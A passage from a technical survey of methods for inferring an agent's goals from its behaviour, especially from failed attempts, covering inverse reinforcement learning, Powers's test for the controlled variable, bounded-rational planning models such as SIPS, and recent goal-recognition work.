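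Their remedy is to train the program against an adversary that picks the situations in which the program falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the program ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program that does nearly as well as possible against an ideal adversary will also do so on any mix of the available situations. In their experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced programs that pursued the wrong goal. The method also needs a reward signal that is right in the unusual cases, so somebody must already know the goal. An observer who doesn't know it can still choose situations in which the candidate goals require different actions.

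### Disturbing the agent to see what it puts right

In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) describes a general procedure of this kind, the *test for the controlled variable*. He held that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to some preferred state. To find out what an agent is keeping steady, an observer can therefore disturb something the agent might be controlling and see whether the agent counteracts the change.

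The observer picks a variable that the agent might be controlling and predicts how a disturbance would change it if nobody resisted. If the actual effect is about as large as predicted, the observer drops the hypothesis that the agent controls the variable. If the effect is much smaller, he looks for what is opposing the disturbance and how the agent senses the variable. He then blocks the sensing, and if the resistance stops, the hypothesis passes the test.

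In Powers's demonstration, three cursors drift across a screen, and a person uses one handle to hold any one of them still. The cursor positions are

C₁ = D₁ + H
C₂ = D₂ − H
C₃ = D₃ + H

where H is the handle position and the Ds are slow disturbances that the person can't see. Moving the handle moves all three cursors, so the handle movements alone don't reveal which one matters. But someone who keeps C₃ at zero has to make H equal to −D₃ at every moment. The handle then tracks that disturbance almost perfectly, with a typical correlation of 0.995 in size, while its correlation with the controlled cursor is only about 0.1. The cursor that matters to the person looks irrelevant because it barely moves.

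In the kitchen, an observer could shut the cupboard door after the person has taken the tin. If the person opens it again, he probably wanted the door open. If he ignores the door but objects when someone takes the tin away, he probably wanted the tin. Shutting the door while the tin is still in the cupboard wouldn't distinguish the two goals, because he would reopen it either way. The observer could also leave the tin on the table beforehand and see whether the person still goes to the cupboard.

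Powers warns that a variable that passes most of the test may only be related to the real one. He imagines a statue that seems to be keeping itself upright, because motors tilt its base to resist a push. A nearby photocell looks like the sensor, but covering it only turns on the floodlights. The real sensors are strain gauges in the base, which detect where the statue's weight presses down. "Stays put" could be related to "is captured" in the same way.

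The test also requires the observer to interfere, so it can't be used on old recordings. An agent that doesn't resist may be unable to, just as an agent that fails may lack ability. The test only rejects candidates that somebody has thought of. Even with three cursors and one handle, a person could be keeping two cursors level, holding all three in a line or making one swing back and forth. Powers considered the number of possibilities unlimited. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can see everything and design the situations, and if the agent always maximises its utility and generalises perfectly. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

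## Inverse reinforcement learning and what it makes of a failure

An observer using inverse reinforcement learning infers the agent's goal from its choices and doesn't need to know which episodes succeeded. But an agent can choose well and still not get what it wanted. Depending on what the observer thinks the agent knew, a failed attempt may be good evidence of the goal, no evidence, or evidence for the wrong goal.

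*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and has to determine the reward function the agent is optimising. In the usual version, the observer has an MDP with the reward function missing, plus a policy or a set of episodes. This version omits what the agent senses because it assumes the agent knows what state it is in. The omission matters a great deal when the agent has failed because it didn't know something.

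### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Number the actions so that action 1 is the observed one in every state. The policy is optimal if, for every state i and every other action a,

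(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) · V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here R lists the reward of each state, and Pₐ(i) lists the probability of reaching each state after taking action a in state i. P₁ collects these lists for the observed actions, and I is the identity matrix. The expression for V equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …, the value of each state to an agent that keeps acting as observed. The condition therefore requires that replacing the observed action with another never leads, on average, to better states.

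In the successful kitchen visit, the person stood at the open cupboard and took the tin when he could have walked away. So V must be at least as high for holding the tin as for being away from the cupboard, though his choice doesn't show how much higher.

Any reward function that is the same in every state, including zero, always meets this condition. Komanduru and Honorio overlook the nonzero constant rewards when they describe a class of problems in which only the zero reward fits. The condition alone can therefore never show that an agent behaved irrationally, because the agent may have been indifferent to the outcome, however badly the episode went.

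Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences about the reward function itself. Their program maximises

Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) · V] − λ Σᵢ |R(i)|

subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of the rewards. The first sum favours rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one. The second favours rewards that are zero in most states, and λ sets how much this counts. These are reasonable tastes, but they are the observer's tastes, and nothing in the agent's behaviour supports them.

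Komanduru and Honorio proposed a related program and calculated how much data it needs when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n² log(nk), provided that some reward makes the observed actions strictly better than the others. They guarantee that the observed policy will be optimal under the reward the program returns, but not that this reward is the agent's own.

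### Agents that usually choose well

Real agents make mistakes, and under a strict optimality condition a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead assume that better actions are more likely. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s, b))

where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions. An agent that chooses like this is *Boltzmann-rational*. The noise parameter α measures how reliably it picks good actions. At zero it chooses at random, and as α rises it approaches a perfect chooser. If α is 1 and one of two actions is better by 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. If the difference is 7, it does so 99.9% of the time.

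The noise affects which action the agent chooses, not how well it carries the action out. An agent whose hand slips has still chosen the right action, so the slip belongs in the transition probabilities. An observer who uses α to account for clumsiness will underestimate how deliberate the attempt was.

To infer the reward, the observer starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice:

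P(R | episodes) ∝ P(R) · Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, R)

The result is a probability for every candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution because very different reward functions can explain the same behavior, which a single answer can hide. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state where the same action can lead to any of three states, including the one it is already in. The agent may like any one of the three. They also showed that Ng and Russell's program returns the most probable reward function under a prior that makes most rewards likely to be near zero, if the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it.

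The prior can encode the kind of goal the observer expects. For a planning problem, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that gives most states low rewards and a few states high ones. For adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure behind locked doors, they used a prior that gives similar rewards to states that differ in only one fact, since it rarely matters whether a door is still locked once the agent has the treasure.

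They tested the method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. Some of the simulated agents had not quite finished learning, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian program's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's program. The observer has to assume how far ahead the agent looks, and Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu find in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption strongly affects how accurate the inferred reward is.

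Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent's policy never changes in response to what it has seen or done. This assumption fits failed attempts badly. Someone who pulls at a door, finds it stuck and leaves has changed his policy in this way, unless the observer includes what he has learned in the state.

### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Some of the ambiguity goes away if the agent is Boltzmann-rational. A reward of zero everywhere predicts random choices, so consistent choices are evidence against it. Doubling every reward makes the agent's choices more consistent, so the scale of the rewards is no longer arbitrary if the observer knows α. If he also has to estimate α, the scale is arbitrary again, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling α.

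*Potential shaping* is harder to get rid of. The observer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a state's potential, Φ(s), to the agent's reward when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. This lowers Q\*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in s, so the differences between actions stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits a 1999 paper with proving that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

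In the kitchen, suppose the open door has a potential of 3, every other state has a potential of 0, the tin has a reward of 10, and there is no discounting. Opening the door now adds 3, and taking the tin or walking away from the open door subtracts 3. The success still totals 10 and both failures still total 0. The person therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants only the tin, although his reward function seems to show that he likes opening the door. The person who also wanted the cupboard aired is different, because he keeps his 3 points when he leaves the open door.

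According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), an observer who knows a Boltzmann-rational agent's whole policy can determine its reward function except for potential shaping. If the agent discounts the future non-exponentially, a different kind of shaping remains ambiguous. Both results assume a complete policy, but an observer who has seen only three kitchen visits has never seen what the person does in most situations.

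Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together reward functions that a given kind of data cannot distinguish. If every reward in a group has the same optimal policies, an observer who only wants to compute an optimal policy can use any of them. But an observer who wants to know whether the person likes open doors cannot find out from that data if the rewards in the group differ on this point.

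Watching the agent in more than one setting can narrow the possible rewards further. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that get a bonus for varying their choices, which makes them behave much like Boltzmann-rational agents. They found that an observer can identify the reward by watching the agent pursue it under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

A stuck door shows why a new environment helps. Suppose the door has opened every time an observer has seen someone pull it, and the observer credits the 3 points to the act of pulling. On every visit so far, the person has lost those points on leaving the open door. If the person knows that the door is stuck, this reward function predicts that he will pull it anyway, because he gets 3 points and never has to return them. If he only wants the tin, he should leave the door alone. A situation in which the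 agent knows it can't succeed is therefore useful to the observer.

### Matching what the agent did on average

Many researchers describe each state by a few measurable features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The *feature expectation* is the average total of each feature over a set of episodes. A program whose feature expectations match the driver's earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, so it can perform as well as the driver even if nobody has found the right weights.

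Different policies can have the same feature expectations, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over episodes that matches the observed averages and is otherwise as even as possible. If actions have certain results, this gives

P(episode) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f lists the episode's feature totals, θ lists the weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program adjusts each weight by comparing the observed average of that feature with the average its current weights predict. If the driver uses more motorway than predicted, the weight on motorway goes up. It stops when the averages agree.

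The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole episodes, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model assigns them to individual actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between the two first stretches and, if he takes the shared one, then chooses between its two continuations. He therefore takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third.

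Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns, and learned how many extra seconds drivers would spend to avoid each one. On 7,403 trips not used for training, the route their program rated most likely shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The average was 72.4% when they predicted the fastest route and 77.3% when they used the Boltzmann-rational model.

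The taxi study contains hardly any failures, partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They split the GPS records into trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough and treated the end of each trip as the driver's intended destination, so a driver who gave up looking for an address would have counted as having arrived. They also discarded about 30% of the trips for being too short, too noisy or too full of loops, and a lost driver is likely to drive in loops.

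Failures can badly mislead a program that matches averages. Suppose it is given all three kitchen visits without labels, and its features are whether the door opened and whether the person got the tin. The door opened in two visits, and he got the tin in one. Suppose the program also treats the three visits as options he could freely choose among. Picking one at random already gives the right averages, so the program assigns both features a weight of zero and infers that he cared about neither the door nor the tin.

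The mistake is to treat bad luck as a choice. If the program's model includes doors that sometimes stick and tins that are sometimes too far back to reach, it can attribute the two failures to these obstacles and detect that he went for the tin whenever he could. Ziebart and colleagues have a version for uncertain results, but it assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, which keeps the calculation manageable. That assumption is reasonable for roads, but less so for someone deciding whether to pull a stuck door again.

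### Demonstrators who fall short

All these methods have trouble when nobody in the data behaves well. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, go back to listing every reward function that fits, but they loosen what it means to fit. For each demonstrator k, the observer declares a limit εₖ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. A reward function r stays on the list if

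max_d (r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k

Here dₖ gives the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, and d ranges over every set of such shares possible in the environment. The rewards are never negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. With a single demonstrator and a limit of zero, this is the original requirement that the behaviour be optimal.

Adding a demonstrator never lengthens the list of rewards. It shortens the list exactly when, under some reward still on it, the new demonstrator would fall short by more than the declared limit. Kim and colleagues give two guarantees about the remaining rewards, both assuming that the declared limits don't rule out the right ones. The first is that the best policy is close to optimal for every remaining reward if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and has small limits. The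 second requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to rule it out, but it doesn't require any demonstrator to be near-optimal.

They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 one-way portals, some of which were shortcuts to the goal. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew the right way to use just one portal and otherwise walked as if there were none. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL.

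The maximum-entropy program did badly because it pooled the data. Even with all 20 demonstrators, only one knew about any given portal, so ignoring the portal looked right in the pooled data. Kim and colleagues' method checks a reward against each demonstrator separately. If a reward makes using a portal look very wasteful, the method can rule it out from the behaviour of the one demonstrator who uses that portal.

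They got a similar result when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use one calculation tool and made errors with the other four. On average, the scores learned by their method ranked a correct answer above one with at most one mistake 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL, which is worse than guessing.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the limits. Knowing how far a demonstrator falls short seems to require knowing the reward function, a circularity like the one that affects success labels. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking the results. Their list also still includes a reward that is the same everywhere. To choose from the list, they look for the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to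 be much worse, so the last step again relies on comparing good and bad behaviour.

Falling short in this sense is different from failing, because the limit applies to a policy's average result and someone with an excellent policy can still be unlucky. If the person in the kitchen had good reason to think he could reach the tin, his policy may have had no shortfall at all, and a generous limit would lose information about what he wanted.

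### What a failed reach is worth

The late failure shows how much depends on beliefs. The cupboard door is open, and the person can reach for the tin or leave. The tin is worth 10 to him if he wants it, the effort of reaching subtracts 1, and leaving is worth 0. The observer at first considers it equally likely that he wants the tin and that he wanted only to have the door open. The open door is worth the same to him whether he reaches or leaves, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

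The person reaches for the tin and misses. Suppose the observer assumes, as in a standard MDP, that he knew it was out of reach. Reaching then has a value of −1 under both goals, because it takes effort and gets him nothing. With α equal to 1, the probability that he reaches is e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.269, under both goals, so the observer's probability for each goal stays at 50%.

If the person instead believed he had an 80% chance of success, reaching was worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to him if he wanted the tin, and still −1 if he wanted only the door open. The probability of reaching is now 0.999 in the first case and 0.269 in the second, so the chance that he wanted the tin rises to 0.999/(0.999 + 0.269), or about 0.79.

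| His believed chance of getting the tin | Value of reaching if he wants the tin | Probability of reaching if he wants the tin | Probability of reaching if he wanted only the door open | Observer's new probability that he wants the tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 7 | 0.999 | 0.269 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 9 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.79 |

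Even if the person were more confident, the observer's probability couldn't rise above 0.79, because someone who wanted only the door open would still reach about a quarter of the time by mistake. A reach that took more effort would be stronger evidence. With an effort of 3, perhaps because he had to climb on a chair, the 80% belief would give a probability of about 0.95. If the observer thought the person chose almost at random, with α at 0.1, the original reach would raise that probability only to 0.58.

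The miss does not affect this calculation. Once the person has reached, whether his hand gets to the tin depends on his arm and the shelf, so the probability of a miss is the same whatever he wanted. A successful reach made with the same belief would also have given 0.79. Standard IRL infers the goal from the decision to try, not from the outcome, except where the outcome affects what the agent does next.

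Suppose he leaves after the miss. If the observer realises that the miss has cut the person's estimate of his chances to 5%, leaving is unsurprising under both goals, and the probability that he wanted the tin falls only from 0.79 to 0.76. If the observer thinks he still believes he has an 80% chance, leaving looks like a terrible choice for anyone who wants a tin, and the probability falls to about 0.005. The observer therefore infers different goals from the same behaviour, depending on whether they assume the person learned from his failure.

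Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give an example of this kind of error. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If an observer assumes the person knew it was closed, he will infer that the person wanted something else, such as a walk, rather than a drink. They describe a similar error about abilities. An observer who wrongly thinks an agent could have done something may conclude that it preferred not to. Someone who wrongly thinks the tin was within easy reach would make this mistake about the person who left without it.

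The observer can also allow for not knowing what the person believed. If he thinks it equally likely that the person knew the tin was out of reach or thought he had an 80% chance of reaching it, the reach gives a probability of about 0.70. This better reflects what the observer knows, but he still has to decide which beliefs were possible and how likely each was.

### IRL and comparing successes with failures

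The late failure ruled out "eventually open" completely when it was labeled, whereas IRL, without a label, reached only 0.79. The label adds information that the actions don't contain, so comparing successes with failures gives a firmer answer, but one that is firmly wrong if the label is wrong. An IRL observer can be just as wrong about the agent's beliefs, but he can vary his assumptions about them and see how his answer changes.

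IRL is the better choice when the agent is balancing several aims. The taxi program measured turns and road types on the same scale, in seconds, whereas a list of successful and failed trips would show only what every successful trip had in common. Comparing successes with failures is more useful when nobody can write down how the environment works, or when the agent's beliefs are unknown but its satisfaction is easy to observe.

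| | IRL | Comparing successes with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A policy or a set of episodes, and usually a model of how actions change the world | Episodes of both kinds, described in a suitable vocabulary; many versions need no model of the world |
| Success labels | None | One for each episode |
| Assumptions about rationality | The agent chooses the best action, chooses better actions more often, or falls short by at most a declared amount | The agent pursued the same goal each time, however badly |
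| Assumptions about beliefs | The agent usually knows the state and how the world works; otherwise the observer must specify its beliefs | None in the comparison itself, though a judge may rely on some when labelling |
| Candidate goals listed beforehand | The observer chooses the states or features and a family of reward functions over them | The observer writes the rules, or chooses the basic statements from which a program builds formulas |
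| Trade-offs between aims | Yes, as relative rewards or weights | No, only a condition that an episode meets or doesn't |
| What stays ambiguous | Potential shaping, the scale of the rewards if the noise is unknown, and whether an odd choice reflects an odd goal or a false belief | Anything that always accompanies the goal, including causes, means and by-products |

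## Inferring goals by modelling how agents plan and err

People often fail because they don't think far enough ahead. Suppose the tin is on a high shelf and a stool is in the hall. Someone who wants the tin and plans far enough ahead will fetch the stool first. The person in the late failure walks past the stool, opens the cupboard, reaches up and misses.

If the observer assumes that people plan perfectly apart from occasional random errors, the fact that the person walked past the stool is strong evidence that he didn't want the tin. Suppose the observer starts out thinking he is equally likely to want the tin or to want only to open the door. Someone who wanted the tin would pass the stool by mistake 5% of the time, and someone who wanted only to open the door would pass it 95% of the time. As before, the reach doesn't change the odds if the person knew he would miss, so the probability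 that he wanted the tin falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

The answer changes if the observer assumes that people who want a tin overlook the stool half the time and then think they can reach the shelf without it. Passing the stool is now only weak evidence against his wanting the tin. Someone who overlooked the stool would almost certainly reach up, while someone who wanted only the door open would still do so about 27% of the time. The probability that he wanted the tin is now 0.66. The observer can infer this without a success label by modelling how someone who wanted the tin could have ended up without it.

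### A planner with a limited budget

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a program that infers goals in this way. SIPS treats the agent as *boundedly rational*, meaning it tries to plan well but can do only so much planning. One of the paper's test problems is the puzzle Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so wasting one can put a gem permanently out of reach.

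The model agent doesn't work out the whole route in advance. It explores possible future states one at a time until it has used up a budget, which varies at random and averaged 38 states in the main experiments. It favours states with a low estimated total cost

f = c + h

where c is the cost of getting to the state and h is a rough guess at the distance left to the goal. The probability of exploring a state next is proportional to exp(−f/γ). With γ at its usual value of 0.1, a state that looks one step better is about 22,000 times as likely to come next, so the agent rarely goes wrong purely at random. Most of its mistakes come from the small budget and the rough guess. In the maze, h ignores locked doors, so a gem just behind a door looks close even if the agent has no key.

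When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the partial plan that leads to the last state it explored. It follows this plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then plans again.

SIPS runs many copies of this model at once. Each copy, called a *particle*, has one candidate goal, one plan for reaching it and a weight.

1. The program starts with several particles for each goal, usually ten.
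2. After each move by the real agent, any particle whose plan has run out plans a little further.
3. The program compares the state that each particle predicted with the state it observes, and multiplies the particle's weight by how well they match. A particle that is one square out keeps only about a three-thousandth of the weight it would have had for a correct prediction.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops weak ones. It can then *rejuvenate* some particles, either by giving them a goal close to the agent's present position or by replanning from around the point where the predicted and observed paths parted.

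The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. The program extends each particle's plan only as far as needed, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every gem. In the keys puzzle it took an average of 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 seconds for a Bayesian IRL program that tried to calculate the value of every state.

### The agent that wastes its only key

In one of the researchers' examples, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It has picked up one key, and two more lie at the bottom of the maze. A careful planner would collect those two first.

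When the agent picks up its first key, SIPS treats all three gems as possible goals. The agent then walks past the door to the red gem, and the program drops red. At step 19 the agent ignores the two keys at the bottom and turns towards the first door guarding the blue gem, which makes blue the most likely goal. At step 21 it uses its key on that door. It can no longer reach any gem, but the program's answer remains blue, because an agent that looks only a short way ahead and ignores locked doors would see going through the first door as progress.

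Bayesian IRL gives the wrong answer here. Its model agent prefers gems it can reach sooner, so the program initially rates red the most likely goal, and red is still ahead when the key is gone. Using up that key is a terrible move for a perfect planner, whichever gem it wants. After that, no gem is reachable, so no later move can be evidence for one gem over another and the probabilities stop changing.

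An older approach, plan recognition as planning, also fails. It compares the most efficient plan for each goal with the most efficient plan that includes the moves so far, and gives a lower probability to goals that make those moves look inefficient. The method assumes the agent can still reach every goal, so once the key is gone there are no plans to compare, and it returns to equal probabilities for all three gems, including the red one it had already ruled out.

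SIPS gets the right answer partly because of what the researchers gave it. They chose a planning heuristic that ignores doors, which is the kind of mistake the agent makes. They also limited the possible goals to three gems. An agent that only wanted to open that door would have moved in the same way, but SIPS could not have inferred that goal.

### How often the program is right

To test whether SIPS infers goals as people do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed a small group of people ten episodes, six of which contained a failure or a clearly poor plan. The paper gives the size of the group as eight in one place and five in another. Every six steps, the participants rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's answers and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL.

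Part of the gap comes from how the two models account for an agent that turns back. In one episode, the agent walks most of the way towards the yellow gem's side of the maze, then goes back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. SIPS switches its inference to blue at once because, under its model, turning back means the agent has made a new plan. Bayesian IRL assumes that the agent chooses each step separately with some noise, so it could easily undo a few steps by accident, and the inferred goal remains yellow.

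The researchers also measured how often each program ranked the true goal first, since a program can agree with people and still be wrong. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in the keys puzzle, because it had too many states for the calculations to finish. The researchers therefore gave a second version the test episodes in advance, so that it could concentrate on the states that would come up. This is impossible in practice but makes a tougher comparison.

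| Share of episode seen | SIPS ranks true gem first | IRL with episodes in advance ranks it first | SIPS probability for true gem | IRL probability for true gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 74% | 44% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Half | 74% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Three quarters | 74% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |

SIPS did better early on, but the IRL program overtook it by the three-quarter mark. In another test, with 20 possible attacks on a computer network, the IRL program with advance access ranked the true goal first 94% of the time after a quarter of the episode and always after half. SIPS did so 65% of the time after a quarter and 87% after half. Plan recognition as planning was generally the most accurate, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation.

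We can learn little about failed attempts from these figures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most of their test problems don't allow irreversible failures, so the tables don't show what is distinctive about SIPS. They also ran these tests without rejuvenation, which they describe as necessary for handling failed plans. The imperfect episodes came from the same model agent that SIPS assumes, which gives it an advantage. When five people controlled the agent in the keys puzzle, SIPS ranked the true gem first 79% of the time after three quarters of the episode. That is encouraging, but the researchers saved a player's moves when the player reached the gem, so this set probably contains no failures either. The evidence on failed plans consists of a few hand-made episodes and the comparison with people's judgements.

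### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the model with people in a larger, more careful study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*. They extended the model so that the agent can also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out a different action from the one it planned. They then removed each kind of mistake in turn to see which ones the model needed.

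In the keys puzzle, 18 people watched 16 episodes. In some, the agent acted optimally. In others, it made a slip such as taking a few false steps, went back for a key, or failed irreversibly. People's average judgements correlated with the full model's inferences at 0.87. In one of the failures, the agent used a key on the first of the doors to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed. People recognised red as the goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the agent could no longer reach it. The full model also inferred red. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of red fell at that moment and the probability of yellow rose, because yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

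The model needed limited planning to match people on episodes with failures or backtracking, and versions without it fitted those episodes much worse. These simpler versions did slightly better than the full model on episodes that contained only slips, where random noise in the actions was enough to explain the behaviour. A version with limited planning but no slips fitted the slip-only episodes badly.

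In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The overall correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people and the full model both inferred that it meant "pear". The Boltzmann-rational model favoured words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to make from "paer". The results for poor plans were less clear, because the Boltzmann-rational model also matched people well on these. This was probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves, which an observer could put down to random error. Slips mattered most in this task, and the version of the model without them did worst on every type of episode.

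The researchers fitted each model's settings to the human judgements, though the full model did well with most other settings. They designed the episodes to make one kind of mistake more likely than another, so the experiment doesn't show how common these mistakes are in ordinary life.

Participants were worse at describing the mistakes. They noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the relevant cases in the keys puzzle and 70% in the blocks task, and correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer a goal from a failed attempt without being able to say what went wrong, or even noticing a mistake.

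### False beliefs and biases

An agent can also plan well and fail because it is wrong about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer these mistaken beliefs from behaviour. In their model, the value that an agent expects from action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, and T contains the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do. Better actions are exponentially more likely, as in Bayesian IRL. Standard IRL assumes that T is correct and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks in which they already know R and solve for T. They can then use these beliefs to infer what the agent wants in a new task.

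One task with a known goal is not enough to infer what a person believes his actions do. If he is trying to get to a particular square, a program can explain every move by supposing that he thinks all moves lead there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain his moves in all of them. The researchers also tried allowing the program to assume only that people mix up actions, so that a person who presses one button may expect the effect of another, but not something impossible.

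In a simulated grid, ordinary IRL failed to recover the rewards of agents with badly wrong beliefs, but the new method succeeded. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags, and they crashed often. The program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. It had no information about where they were trying to land, but it helped them by replacing each action with one whose real effect was closest to what they seemed to expect. With this help, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

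This is good evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show what the players believed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly would also do better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too complex to plan with. The method also needs tasks in which someone already knows the goal, so an observer who has only unexplained failures can't use it.

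Some mistakes come from how people weigh the future. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in hours, a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. Eating biscuits is worth 6 to him, and enjoying dinner an hour later is worth 10, but he can't do both. Three hours before the biscuits, they are worth 6/4 = 1.5 and dinner is worth 10/5 = 2, so he resolves to wait for dinner. Once he is in front of the biscuits, they are worth 6 and dinner is worth only 10/2 = 5, so he eats them.

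If a person who wants to avoid biscuits eats one, an observer who models errors only as random noise can dismiss the lapse. After a week of such lapses, the observer will conclude that the person prefers biscuits. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) instead infer preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. This can work well if the observer's model includes the agent's actual flaw.

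### Recognising goals in 2026

One approach to *goal recognition*, the problem of choosing an agent's goal from a list, is to learn what a particular agent's imperfect behaviour looks like. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) train a separate policy for each goal by imitating agents known to be pursuing it, then check which policy best predicts a new agent's actions. They give the example of a man who always walks to the shop through a park to the north, although going east first is just as quick. If he sets off east, he is probably going to work instead.

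In a grid version of this example, their programs identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% of the route. A program that had learned its own best routes did no better than guessing. When the agent had six possible goals and made pointless turns before every action, the simplest version scored an F1 of 0.84 after seeing 30% of the episode, compared with 0.57 for the program that had learned its own routes. That program did slightly better than the simplest version when the agent took direct routes and had only two or four possible goals. The tests include detours, noise and favourite routes, but no failed plans. GRAIL would need failed attempts by agents with known goals to learn what failure looks like.

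Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, account for actions unrelated to the goal. If a cook picked up a plate that no soup recipe called for, an earlier program would rule out soup as the goal, whereas theirs only makes it less probable. However, their model generates behaviour from plans that would work if the agent finished them, so it would presumably have to treat a plan that could never succeed as a series of irrelevant actions.

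Language models can also recognise goals without special training. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of the actions from a plan. They compared the models with a conventional program that counts how many of the steps necessary for each goal have already happened. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal was among those rated most likely.

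| Program | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 96.9% |
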